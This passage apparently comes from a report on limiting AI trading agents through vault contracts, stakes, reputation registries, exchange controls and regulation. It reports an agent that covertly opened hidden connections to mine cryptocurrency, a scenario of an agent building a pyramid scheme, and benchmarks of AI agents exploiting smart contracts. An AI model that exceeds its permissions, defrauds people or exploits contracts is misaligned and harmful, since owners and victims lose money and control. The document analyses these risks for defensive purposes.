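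The system also attempts a repair before it pays anything. If an agent deletes too much from a database, a saved copy may restore most of it, and the stake then covers only the remaining loss. A vault cannot use this step, because nobody can undo a settled swap. Recourse excludes irreversible transfers, so it would not have compensated the owner of Lobstar Wilde. A trading contract would therefore need its own rule for measuring losses.

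In simulated database failures, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) compared with permission checks and local repair. An ordinary escrow company applying the same payout rule achieved the same reduction. The blockchain changes only whom the parties have to trust. An escrow company can refuse to hear a complaint or keep the money, whereas the contract pays a successful claim even if the operator won't cooperate. That matters to an owner who has never met the operator, but much less to one who already trusts a third party to hold the deposit.

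Someone also has to watch for false claims, because Recourse pays any properly documented claim that nobody disputes. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate when a watcher would bother. Let b be the claimant's bond, γ × b the disputer's bond, c the cost of inspecting the claim, and p the probability that the claim is false. The watcher's expected gain from disputing it is

p × b − (1 − p) × γ × b − c

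This is positive when p exceeds (γ + c ÷ b) ÷ (1 + γ). If both bonds are $500 and an inspection costs $20, disputing a claim is worthwhile when it is more than 52% likely to be false. With bonds of $50, the threshold rises to 70%, so many small claims that are probably false would go unopposed. Halving the disputer's bond to $25 lowers the threshold to 60%, but also makes it cheaper to obstruct honest claims.

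Other designs test the agent's work directly. In a discussion thread about *ERC-8004* on the Ethereum Magicians forum, the developers of AgentChain describe a system in which a worker locks up a deposit and submits the result of a computation. The result stands unless someone challenges it, normally within 24 hours. If someone does, the two sides narrow the disputed part of the computation to an eighth of its length in each round. Eleven rounds reduce four billion steps to one, which settles the dispute, and the winner collects both deposits.

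This works only for computations with one correct answer. AgentBond, which another developer presents in the same thread, leaves less clear-cut disputes to three reviewers, who compare the client's request with the agent's script and output. Two votes decide the case, and a slashed deposit goes to the client. The descriptions of both systems come from their builders, and the contracts they point to run on test networks, where tokens have no monetary value. This is typical of the field, where most work on staking, reputation and insurance for agents still consists of local protocols, architectural proposals or single prototypes, according to the survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026).

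### Burned and paid-out stakes

A contract can destroy ("burn") a slashed stake or pay it to the victim. Both punish the operator, but paying the victim also compensates for the loss. Ethereum burns nearly all of what it takes from validators, which is reasonable when an offence threatens the whole network and has no particular victim. When a trading agent causes a loss in a vault, however, the vault's owner is a particular victim who could be compensated.

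Suppose the penalty for the operator's scheme is $2,000. If the contract burns it all, the owner still has a $493 loss. If the owner receives it all, the owner ends up $1,507 ahead and has a reason to hope for breaches or invent them. The contract could instead pay the owner $493 and burn the rest, which covers the loss and still punishes the operator.

Hu and Rong recommend sending slashed funds to affected users or to the people who check on agents, but they warn about staged violations. An operator that put up the whole stake would only be paying itself, but it could profit if other people supplied the deposit. For example, an operator backed by $20,000 from outside investors could open a vault under another name, break the rules in a way that harms that vault, and collect the investors' money as compensation. Large rewards for the first person to report a violation create a similar problem,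 because a dishonest operator can report itself from a second wallet and recover part of its stake. Slashing only for objective, reproducible faults, as Hu and Rong propose, rules out invented violations but not real ones committed on purpose. Burning part of the penalty makes deliberate violations less attractive.

### Restaking and EigenLayer

A small operator may not have $20,000 to lock away. Restaking lets one deposit secure several services at once, and the depositor doesn't have to run any of them. On EigenLayer, the best-known restaking system, people deposit ether that already secures Ethereum, or tokens that represent such ether. They then choose a firm to run services with that backing (BlockEden.xyz, 2025). Each service sets its own slashing conditions and pays for the security it receives. An operator of trading agents could in principle get a stake this way and pay its backers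 a fee.

However, services that share a deposit can't each claim all of it. If $100,000 backs five services and one takes $60,000, the other four have $40,000 left between them. EigenLayer's slashing rules deal with this by having the firms assign separate portions of their stake, each slashable by only one service. Ethereum itself may still slash the underlying ether if a validator signs conflicting blocks.

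CoinPaprika's *EigenLayer restaking* dates the launch of slashing to April 2025 and puts total deposits at more than $18 billion in February 2026. AlexaBlockchain reported about 40 live services when slashing began, and BlockEden.xyz gave almost the same number in December 2025. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much money, if any, was staked on the conduct of AI agents.

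For agents, EigenLayer's developers offer a set of products called EigenCloud. One of them, EigenCompute, runs an agent's program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that can prove which code it ran. According to Cantina's *Why EigenCloud is the next story in this series*, EigenCompute was available as an early (alpha) release on the live network. EigenCompute could help expose an operator that secretly replaced an agent's code. But Hu and Rong point out that an agent can also prove it faithfully carried out a harmful policy.

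Another product, EigenAI, runs a language model so that the same input always produces the same output on the same hardware. Anyone with that hardware can repeat a request and use a mismatch as evidence of cheating. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a protocol that can enforce the result economically. Cantina presents this enforcement as a later step, with stake and slashing backing the check "over time".

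EigenCloud says that EigenLayer "enforces consequences, slashing and redistribution, when rules are violated", and Kim (2026) reports that both functions were complete by February 2026. Redistribution sends slashed money to a recipient instead of burning it, so EigenLayer had the basic mechanism for compensating a victim. By contrast, EigenCloud describes slashable insurance for commerce between agents as a belief that guides its roadmap.

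### Reputation as something to lose

An operator with a good record has something to lose even without a deposit. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation as capital that brings in future business. Their model measures it by the level of an agent's ratings (F) and the maturity of its record (M). The amount of business, v(F, M), increases with both, so an average rating of 95 from 500 clients brings in more business than the same average from five. At each point the operator can stay honest and keep earning, or cheat once, destroy its reputation and start again from a worse position.

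Suppose the operator earns $1,000 a year from each of 20 vaults and can gain $493 by cheating one owner. If discovery would drive away half of the owners for a year, the operator would lose $10,000 in fees. Even a 10% chance of discovery therefore means an expected loss of $1,000, about twice the gain. The expected loss is smaller if the operator can quickly win back clients under a new name.

Stakes and reputation make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A new operator with no reputation to lose can still post a deposit, while an established one risks its reputation as well as its deposit. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a stake makes cheating less attractive but can also make honest work more expensive, which can change how much effort the agent puts into quality. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's identities on different blockchains, combines stakes with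 reputation by permanently recording when an agent's stake is slashed. The agent can't remove the record by cutting its link to the blockchain where the offence happened.

A public record can also help the owner decide how much freedom to give an agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, the public history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold that someone sets for a particular task. The vault's owner might start an unknown agent with a cap of $500 a day and raise it to $10,000 after six good months. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that agents can inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. In trading, six good months in a calm market are little evidence of how the agent will behave in a crash.

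### The three registries of ERC-8004

Reputation works better if clients can find it, and ERC-8004 provides a common place to record it. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it, according to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*. The standard is meant for agents and clients from different organisations that have not dealt with each other before, and it consists of three registries, which are smart contracts that anyone can read.

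The identity registry gives each agent a numbered, transferable token. The token links to a file that describes the agent, lists its network addresses, and states which kinds of checks it supports. Whoever owns the token controls the identity. Singh notes that if the owner sells the token, the agent's reputation goes to the buyer.

The reputation registry holds feedback. If the vault's owner wanted to report that the agent had lost 3.2% in a month, the record would look roughly like this:

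| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's number in the identity registry |
| Client | The address of the owner's wallet |
| Value and decimals | −32 with one decimal place, meaning −3.2 |
| Up to two tags | "tradingYield" and "month" |
| Endpoint (optional) | The network address of the service under review |
| File link and hash (optional) | A longer report, with a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes |

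The longer report can include proof that the client paid the agent, for instance through x402. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that the contract stores only the value, the decimals, the tags and whether the client has withdrawn the feedback. The endpoint, link and hash go into the blockchain's event log, which other contracts cannot read. A vault that automatically raised the daily cap for well-rated agents would therefore need outside help to distinguish a paying client's rating from anyone else's.

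In the deployed version, any address may write feedback except those of the agent's owner and its authorised operators. Earlier versions were stricter. The revision published as Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required the agent's side to sign an authorisation before a client could leave a rating. This made unsolicited ratings harder to post, though according to the text, fake clients could still inflate a score. It also let an operator silence critics by withholding the signature. The deployed version prevents this but lets strangers, including competitors, rate an agent.

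Clients can withdraw feedback but not erase it, and anyone can attach a response, such as evidence of a refund. The registry doesn't calculate an official score. Some participants in the proposal's discussion argued that a single number would invite manipulation and favour a monopoly, so outside services decide how to weigh the records.

The validation registry is for checks on the work itself. An agent names a verifier and links to the work, and the verifier responds with a number from 0 to 100. In the first draft by De Rossi and colleagues, the verifier could be a single trusted agent, a k-of-n committee, or a service with a stake, which might repeat the job and compare the results. Other verifiers might check a proof from a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output.

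A verifier's stake in this system mainly guarantees an honest check and doesn't automatically compensate the agent's client. The standard leaves incentives and slashing to each verification service, so an owner who wants compensation for the agent's misconduct needs a separate contract, such as the one in the $20,000 example.

All three registries serve the idea that larger sums should have stronger checks. ERC-8004's examples range from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. Hu and Rong define four levels, T0 to T3. At T0, an agent that only reads public data can mostly rely on its own description of itself. Small, reversible payments call for a modest refundable bond and a minimum reputation. For high-stakes actions, Hu and Rong want proof or several independent checks, plus a stake or insurance that matches the worst possible loss. For critical cases, they add multi-signature approval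 and human control. If an agent attempts something beyond its current level, the system must require the extra evidence before the action goes ahead. Under this scheme, a good reputation score alone should never be enough to give an agent access to the whole $100,000.

The validation registry, which would support the higher levels, is not yet in official use. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed the identity and reputation registries as live on the main networks but the validation registry only on test networks, while a working group was settling how TEE proofs should work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no deployment of the validation registry on a main network up to 13 May. On 9 September, Singh reported that the developers had withdrawn it for rework, although the other two registries were running on more than twenty networks. For now, an owner who wants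 staked verification has to arrange it with an individual provider. Singh gives the example of EigenCloud, which combines ERC-8004 identities with its own verifiable computing.

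## The case against relying on blockchain controls

The owner of the $100,000 could cap trades at $2,000 without a smart contract by keeping the money at an exchange that offers such a limit. Critics of blockchain controls therefore question what the contract adds. They also point out that smart contracts carry risks an exchange account doesn't, and that brokers, regulators and courts were restraining trading programs long before staking penalties existed.

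### What agents gain from a blockchain

Some of the doubts come from inside the industry. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the field for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, an academic group partly funded by industry partners. One of the survey's editors, Ari Juels, is also chief scientist of Chainlink Labs, which develops oracles. The survey concludes that the industry has so far mostly shown that agents can make payments through its systems, and has yet to show, with numbers, what those systems offer agents that centralised ones don't.

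They also reject a common sales claim, that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets the agent trade without a person approving each step, but agents can already do this through ordinary financial software, and whoever runs the servers can still switch the agent off. A blockchain does offer neutrality and resistance to censorship. It processes an agent's payments like any others, and outsiders find them hard to block. This may not benefit an owner who wants someone to block the agent's bad trades.

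Still, Allen and colleagues think agents could use some ideas from blockchains. People follow many unwritten rules. A human fund manager knows without being told not to put a client's savings into a token that a relative launched yesterday. Contracts between people can therefore stay vague, and a court can fill the gaps. Agents follow unwritten rules less reliably and respond less to the threat of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Blockchain protocols are designed for strangers who may have no court to turn to, so their rules are exact, and breaking them is either impossible or expensive.

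The survey modestly proposes spending caps, limits on how often an agent may transact, and circuit breakers. A circuit breaker suspends an agent that spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour, much as a stock exchange halts trading in a crash. Allen and colleagues want these controls because a bad rating appears only after the money has gone, too late for reputation alone to prevent the loss.

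None of these controls has to run on a blockchain, though.

### Limits on a company's servers

In November 2026, Coinbase announced Agent Controls, a trade cap, a 24-hour cap and an automatic stop that run on the company's own servers. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, users change the settings through their Coinbase login, which requires a password and a second factor, so an agent cannot raise its own limits. This separates the model from its limits, as supporters of vaults want, without a smart contract.

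Coinbase's controls work better than the example vault in some respects. According to its documentation, the daily limit covers the preceding 24 hours, so an agent can't use one day's limit just before midnight and the next day's just after. The limits also apply to US stocks and futures. Closing a position doesn't count towards them, so a cap can't prevent an exit from a falling market. The agent cannot withdraw money, and can send it out only as an x402 payment of up to 5 USDC to an approved data provider. Coinbase warns that its servers don't enforce a research budget that is only an instruction to the agent.

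Limits on an agent's trading also have gaps, and they apply only if the owner sets them. Coinbase estimates an order's value when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a market order can cost more than the estimate. An owner can fix the number of dollars to spend, but to control how many tokens those dollars buy, the agent has to place a limit order, which sets the worst acceptable price.

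The automatic stop would be awkward to build into a vault, because the contract would need a trustworthy price for every token it held. Coinbase already has prices because it runs a market. With a 5% threshold on $100,000, the agent stops placing trades once the portfolio is worth less than $95,000. The stop doesn't sell the tokens already held, so if the agent has put everything into one token, an owner who doesn't step in still bears any further loss.

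Defenders of the vault reply that Coinbase's controls depend on the company's goodwill and financial health. Coinbase writes the rules, enforces them and can change them, and the owner cannot inspect the code. Coinbase also makes users "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorising what their agents do. Customers of FTX, an exchange that collapsed in November 2022, waited more than two years for the first repayments.

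A company can also withdraw a service without failing. A week after Agent Controls, Coinbase launched a plugin for trading inside ChatGPT. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches trading plugin for ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI's rules for plugins still prohibited investment trades, and that neither company had explained how the plugin complied. If OpenAI enforced its rules, users would suddenly lose that route to their accounts, whereas a vault's owner can switch to different software and carry on.

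The vault also depends on a company. It holds a stablecoin, and Allen and colleagues point out that the largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when authorities request it to enforce sanctions. An owner who chose a blockchain so that no company could interfere with the money would have to hold something other than digital dollars.

### Wallets that split the key

Wallets that use threshold signing to split a private key fall between the exchange account and the vault. Cobo, a crypto custody company, sells such wallets. In a common 2-of-3 arrangement, the agent's software would hold one share, the wallet company another, and the owner a third as a backup.

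To trade, the agent sends the proposed transaction to the company, whose servers check it against the owner's rules, such as a $2,000 cap. If the transaction complies, the company uses its share of the signing key to help compute the signature. Otherwise the company refuses, and the agent's share alone cannot produce a valid signature. This setup needs no smart contract, so the same rules can cover many blockchains, and changing them costs no gas.

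This arrangement is weak because the rules exist only on the wallet company's servers. Once two holders of key shares have signed, the network will carry out any transaction, including one that sends away the whole $100,000. The operator and a corrupt employee of the wallet company could therefore empty the account if they worked together. With the vault, the contract would still apply its limits to any request from the agent's key, whoever had approved it.

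| | Exchange account with agent limits | Split-key wallet (2-of-3) | Vault contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules? | The owner, in the app; the company, by changing its software | The owner, in the company's settings; the company, by changing its software | Whoever holds the key to the settings or the code |
| Whom must the owner trust? | The company, with both the money and the rules | The company, to apply the rules and not to conspire with the operator | The programmers, the key holders, any price source |
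| What if the company fails or withdraws? | Trading stops, and the owner may wait years for the money | The owner needs the operator's share as well as the backup | The contract keeps running, and the owner needs other software to reach it |

For someone who already keeps savings at a regulated exchange, the setup in the first column is probably good enough and much less trouble. The vault makes more sense when the owner and operator have no company they both trust, or when the owner wants to use exchanges that exist only as smart contracts.

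### Agents with wallets of their own

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025), Marino and Juels argue that an AI agent is more dangerous with access to a blockchain than with access to a bank account. They reason that on a blockchain no bank can freeze an account, nobody can reverse a payment, addresses don't reveal who is behind them, and contracts let strangers do business without trusting each other.

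They derive three kinds of harm from these properties. "Autonomy" means nobody can stop a harmful agent's transactions or undo them. "Anonymity" means investigators may be unable to trace the harm to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent caused it. "Automaticity" means an agent can recruit helpers who don't trust it, because a smart contract guarantees their payment.

In the main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if somebody finds the agent and shuts it down, the contract stays on the blockchain and keeps taking money from new victims.

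Marino and Juels concede that the four properties have gaps. Exchanges identify many customers when they turn crypto into cash, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, Ethereum has rolled back transactions at least once, and some contracts include an emergency exit. Marino and Juels rely on these gaps for many of their proposed defences, and their list includes spending limits, multi-signature wallets and kill switches for contracts. Two prominent critics of giving agents crypto therefore suggest controls much like those in the example vault.

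Marino and Juels's argument is therefore mainly against giving an agent an ordinary private key. An agent that can only swap listed tokens inside a vault cannot launch a contract or pay an accomplice. But a vault restrains only agents whose owners choose to use one. An owner who wants to run a pyramid scheme won't use one, and an agent may also obtain cryptocurrency on its own. Marino and Juels cite researchers at Alibaba who discovered that one of their agents had, without being asked, opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency.

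### Contracts as targets

A vault replaces trust in the agent with trust in the vault's code. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" and argues that "a human process is actually a security feature" (*AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, 2025). A bank clerk who sees a customer's life savings going to an unfamiliar account can hold the payment and call the customer, but a smart contract with a bug automatically pays anyone who sends a request that exploits it.

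The post presents a test of how well AI agents find such mistakes. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a copy of a contract on a simulated blockchain and has an hour to take money from it. Ten models, with eight attempts each, together succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

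The models' training data may have covered some of these thefts, so the results for newer cases are more informative. Three models together succeeded on 19 (about 56%) of the contracts that attackers hit after the models' training data ended, for up to $4.6 million in total. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum.

These contracts were all known to be faulty, so the results measure the attacker's skill, not the share of contracts that are unsafe. In a test more relevant to owners, Xiao and colleagues had two models examine 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. The models found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One full pass with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of only $218. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, an actual attacker used it to take about $1,000.

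The profit was tiny partly because the contracts held little money. If a vault holding $100,000 were as likely to have a flaw as those contracts, about 1 in 1,425, an attacker could expect to make $70 for every $1.22 spent searching. The vault would have to be nearly 60 times safer before searching became unprofitable. A short, carefully tested contract may well be that much safer than the contracts in the search, which were new tokens on Binance Smart Chain. But many owners are likely to use the same vault code, and one flaw in it would expose all of them.

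Later results are worse for defenders. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an updated SCONE-bench with 12 contracts whose exploits became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulated funds. The next-best model took about $20 million. Twelve cases is a small sample, and Anthropic was testing its own models, but the models could not have memorized these exploits in training.

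Exposure to the flaws during training may explain part of the high scores in other tests. In February 2026, OpenAI and two partners published a similar benchmark, EVMBench, in which the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) found that about 36 of EVMBench's 40 code collections were older than August 2025, so the models could have seen them in training. The same agents also gave unstable results when looking for flaws, and tests on newer incidents contradicted EVMBench's conclusion that finding a flaw is the main obstacle. The paper appeared two months before the Mythos result.

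Xiao and colleagues reply that defenders can use the same models. A developer can have an agent attack a vault on a simulated blockchain before anyone deposits money, and since each attempt costs about a dollar, there is little reason not to. Repairs are harder. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), which covers 541 cases, the best model at repairing contracts fixed 22.6% of the easy ones and only 11.1% of the hard ones, while the best attackers scored above 25% on the hard cases. Attacking was also cheap, with DeepSeek V4 coming fairly close to the strongest model at $0.37 per case.

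An AI agent's failure to break a contract doesn't prove that the contract is safe. Allen and colleagues make this point about AI security analysis in general, which searches for a working attack. Formal verification, a mathematical check that the code meets a stated rule in every possible case, can give stronger assurance, but it covers only the rules that someone thought to write down. It is more promising for a vault with six simple checks than for a large lending system.

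### Upgrade keys

A smart contract's code normally cannot change, even when someone finds a flaw. Many developers get round this by using two contracts. The first has a permanent address and holds the money, and it looks up the rules in the second. Whoever holds the upgrade key can point the first contract to new rules in a single transaction.

Whoever holds the upgrade key can replace the vault's rules with any others, including one that sends all the funds to a single address. They can remove the $2,000 cap, the token list and the ban on withdrawals all at once. If the operator holds the key, the vault's limits are only a promise by the operator. If the company that wrote the vault's code holds it, the owner is trusting that company much as a Coinbase customer trusts Coinbase, possibly with less legal protection.

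Allen and colleagues describe the same tension in larger blockchain projects. Token holders run many of these projects by vote, in principle with no one in charge. But these projects also have a "security council", a small group that can overturn votes using a multi-signature wallet. The councils exist to stop fraud and hostile takeovers, but they also let a few people override the rules.

A time lock on upgrades lets the owner withdraw the money before bad new rules take effect. But it also delays good changes, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw is while the old code is still running. Some developers add a separate key that can only pause trading. A thief who steals that key can stop trading but can't take the money, and the owner can still withdraw it if the contract allows withdrawals during a pause.

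The example vault does not need an upgrade key because it has one owner, who can move the money to a corrected vault if the code proves faulty. A pooled fund with thousands of investors cannot move them all so easily, so the case for an upgrade key is much stronger there.

### Brokers, regulators and courts

Conventional finance already limits trading software from outside. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The broker's systems must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks directly and generally cannot leave them to the customer whose program is trading.

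The market access rule works only if firms comply with it. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, and the regulator later fined it $12 million for breaking the rule. Knight's checks had failed, but the regulator had a known firm to investigate and punish, and the firm's own capital absorbed the loss.

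In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must limit the size and price of orders and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. These duties apply whether a language model or an older kind of program chose the trade. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, addressed the supervision of algorithmic trading again in a February 2026 briefing.

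Gong adds that before an agent can trade in conventional finance, somebody has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and settle who is liable. This partly explains why firms have moved slowly. Gong cites a 2024 survey by British regulators in which 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decisions, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

Courts can also deal with conduct that no one described in advance. The operator's price-pushing scheme in the previous section got past the vault's limits, and a staking penalty could apply only under a rule written beforehand. A court could look at the whole pattern, order the operator to hand over its records, and ask what the trades were for.

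Allen and colleagues describe a related problem with shared investment algorithms. Outsiders can copy a public strategy or trade ahead of it, while insiders who know a secret strategy can trade against the investors. Regulated markets let firms keep their strategies private and rely on investor-protection law to deter insiders. Without that law, a blockchain project needs a technical substitute. One proposal is to randomise the agent's trades inside a sealed processor so that even insiders cannot predict them exactly.

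All of this assumes that the authorities can find someone to hold responsible. When an agent swaps tokens directly with a smart contract, no broker is involved to apply the market access rule. American money-transmission rules mostly apply where people exchange crypto for ordinary money. In 2019 regulators extended them to services that disguise where crypto came from, and prosecutors have since charged the people behind one such service, Tornado Cash. But Allen and colleagues ask who the operator would be if an agent funded, launched and ran a service by itself.

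The vault's owner can complain to a regulator or sue if the operator is a registered firm in the same country, but may have no one to sue if the operator is known only by a wallet address and a username. An exchange might identify the operator when the operator cashes out, or a stablecoin issuer might freeze the proceeds, but either could take months. Few people would hire a lawyer over the $493 that the scheme cost, even against a firm with a known address. Contract limits and stakes have an advantage here because they work without anyone knowing the operator's name.

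### Hard limits in the wallet, judgement elsewhere

Most of these objections are to making a smart contract do everything. In a hybrid design, the vault contract applies only the rules that need no interpretation, such as its caps and token list. An outside company or person handles what needs judgement, such as a suspicious run of trades or a sudden loss. An arbitrator or court settles disputes over compensation and has to decide what counts as evidence.

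The outside checker should be able to refuse a trade or pause the agent, but never to raise a limit. If a thief takes over the checker, or the company behind it goes bankrupt, the vault's own limits still apply. The owner keeps the key that changes the settings, and any change that loosens them takes effect only after a delay.

Gong calls the general aim "bounded autonomy", which means increasing how much people can safely delegate rather than how much freedom the machine has. Companies can build something similar without a blockchain. The Paypers reports that Coinbase's ChatGPT plugin can combine server limits with a confirmation card that the user must approve before each order. That is safe but slow, and an agent that needs approval for every order can hardly trade on its own. Marino and Juels suggest asking for human approval only when a transaction looks unusual. They also want research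 into how agents might deceive people into approving things automatically.

A hybrid doesn't remove the risk of a flaw in the vault's code, because an attacker who finds one can call the contract directly and bypass the outside checker. The simplest and best protection is to limit the money at stake. Coinbase advises customers to give an agent a separate portfolio with only as much money as they are willing to risk. An owner who puts $20,000 in the vault and keeps the other $80,000 where the agent has no access can lose at most $20,000, even if every rule in the contract fails.

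## Can a contract recognise a bad trade or a broken promise?

In the hybrid design, the vault applies the rules that need no interpretation and people judge everything else. How well this protects the owner depends on how much misconduct code can recognise. Caps and automatic penalties will deal with most misconduct if most of it breaks rules that code can check, but if most of it passes every check, the owner depends mainly on the people judging it.

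### Losing trades and dishonest trades

A losing trade and a dishonest one can look identical on the ledger. Losses are too common for a contract to avoid this problem by making the operator pay for every one. Of the groups of active owners that Barton and colleagues identify in DX Terminal Pro, the most successful was the 87 people who used the sliders and wrote strategies but never used the chat. Only 41% of them finished in profit. An operator that had to compensate every losing client would in effect be insuring clients against falling prices. Meanwhile, a dishonest operator could cheat without penalty in a rising market, as long as its clients' vaults still showed a gain.

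The promise therefore has to concern conduct. Hua and colleagues call a promise objective if a formal rule can settle whether the agent kept it, and subjective if someone has to interpret it. Many promises that an owner might want lie somewhere in between, because a program could check them if it had the right evidence:

| Promise to the owner | What a program needs to check it | What remains uncertain |
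|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays an unlisted address | The vault's own transactions | Nothing, and the vault can block the payment in advance |
| The operator never trades a token within 24 hours of the vault's buying it | The ledger and a list of the operator's wallets | Whether the operator has other wallets |
| The agent gets approval for each trade above $2,000 | A signed approval of that exact trade | Whether the owner understood it |
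| The operator runs the model and prompt it advertised | Evidence from the operator's computers | Whether the evidence is genuine |
| The agent never trades recklessly | A definition of "recklessly" | Nearly everything |

Changing the software can also change whether a program can check a promise. If the owner approves a trade by pressing a button, a program can check for the approval, but if the owner writes "sure, if you think so" in a chat, someone has to decide whether that counts as approval.

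### What stopped a trade in DX Terminal Pro

DX Terminal Pro is the largest available test of how agents behave inside such limits. Over 21 days, the software called the model 7.5 million times, and the agents carried out roughly 300,000 actions on the blockchain and deployed more than 5,000 of their users' ether. All the agents used the same model, and the developers did not change it, the prompt template or the checks during the test. The developers also wrote the study. Outsiders can inspect the trades on the blockchain, but the findings about the agents' reasoning come from the company's own logs.

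The vault contract let the agent's key request only swaps, and the company's software screened each command before it reached the blockchain. Users could cap each trade at between 5% and 100% of the available ether and set a slippage limit between 0.1% and 50%, but it is less clear whether the contract also enforced these limits. The contract's documentation lists both settings, while Barton and colleagues describe them as "hard backend constraints" and don't say whether the contract itself would have rejected an oversized trade. If only the company's software enforced them, the limits depended on the company as much as Coinbase's limits depend on Coinbase, and someone who stole the agent's key could have traded a whole vault at a terrible price.

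Some other limits existed only in the prompt. For instance, the agents had instructions to wait about 40 minutes before buying back a token they had just sold. A contract could easily enforce this pause, since it would need only the times of the two trades. But the prompt made an exception for urgent instructions from the owner, and a contract cannot determine whether "get back in if it looks strong" counts as urgent.

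The 99.9% settlement rate is weak evidence of how well the system worked, because it excludes rejected commands. The rate could still have been 99.9% if the checks had rejected half of the model's proposals.

### Failures inside the limits

Before the launch, the developers ran simulated agents and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify 4,900 samples of their reasoning. These tests showed that the agents tended to cite invented rules such as "Hierarchy rule #2". They almost stopped doing this after the developers removed legal-sounding language from the prompt and told the agents that their earlier decisions were context, not precedent. No vault could have caught the problem, because a sale based on an invented rule looks like any other sale.

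Software can partly check a stated reason. In the final version, an agent could attach the label of the owner's strategy it was carrying out. A program can reject a label that doesn't exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", but it can't tell whether a sale labelled "strategy 1" follows from that strategy.

Another failure was closer to a broken promise. Users set how actively they wanted their agent to trade on a scale from 1 to 5. In one test version, agents at level 5 traded in 8.3% of their turns and agents at level 3 in 10.7%, so users who had asked for the most trading got less than those who chose the middle setting. The prompt had suggested minimum rates for doing nothing, and the model treated them as targets. A single vault's history would not have revealed the mistake, which appeared only when the developers compared many agents. They fixed it before launch, and in the live event the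 share of turns with a trade rose from 2.8% at the lowest setting to 16.8% at the highest.

On the third day of the live event, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents did not communicate, but they read the same market data, and each purchase increased the volume and momentum that the next agents saw. Barton and colleagues suspect that the shared model and prompt made the rush bigger, though they can't separate this effect from ordinary speculation. Each vault could have obeyed its limits throughout, and its contract could not have detected the rush because it checks only that vault's trades.

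They also counted 3,878 selling cascades, which they define as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. Even if all 300,000 blockchain actions were trades, they would average about 100 every ten minutes, or eight for each of the twelve tokens, so ten sales in that time is busier than average. Many of the cascades may have been no more than busy spells. The largest was more striking, with 438 sales of one token and a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents.

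An agent can also ruin its owner by trading too often. At the event's fee of 2.3% per swap, an agent that moves its whole $100,000 vault into another token once a day has $97,700 after the first day and $95,453 after the second. At constant prices, it keeps

$100,000 × 0.977²¹ ≈ $61,300

after 21 days, or about 61% of the original amount. Every one of the trades is valid. The example vault's daily cap would reduce the loss, but only by making the trades smaller, without any test of whether they had a purpose.

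When a human broker trades a client's account mainly to earn commissions, American law calls it churning, and a court considers the broker's motive as well as the number of trades. A smart contract can only count trades and add up their value. The owner could use one to limit total purchases and sales to $100,000 in any 30 days, so that fees never exceed $2,300 a month. The rule is sensible, but an agent could still waste the entire allowance, and an agent that had used it up could not sell in a crash.

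Vague instructions seem to have been bad for the owners too. Those who specified when to sell or changed particular settings were 4.2 times as likely to make a profit as those who told the agent to outperform or pick winners. The owners chose their own instructions, so those who gave specific ones may simply have been better investors. Still, someone can check afterwards whether the agent followed a specific instruction.

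### Verifiable Agent Insurance

Hua and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, have built the most developed system for checking promises after the event. They call it verifiable agent insurance (VAI). It resembles a slashing contract, but most of the work goes into producing evidence that the operator cannot quietly change:

1. The operator picks a rule from a catalogue and fills in the details. The catalogue covers permission for destructive actions, the permitted scope of an action, payments, recipients of data, and limits on counts and amounts. A smart contract stores digital fingerprints of the rule and its details, so the operator cannot alter them later.
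2. The operator deposits a reserve that covers at least one payout. With a payout of 0.1 ether and a reserve of 1 ether, the contract can pay ten claims.
3. As the agent works, software records every use of a tool, with its inputs and result, and every approval. After each record it signs a fingerprint of everything so far and sends this to the user. It also posts fingerprints to the blockchain at intervals. The operator keeps the records themselves, because they may contain private information.
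4. A user who notices a violation files a challenge, posts a bond and attaches the latest signed fingerprint.
5. The operator has three days to send the records to a verifier, which compares them with the fingerprints and then runs the rule.
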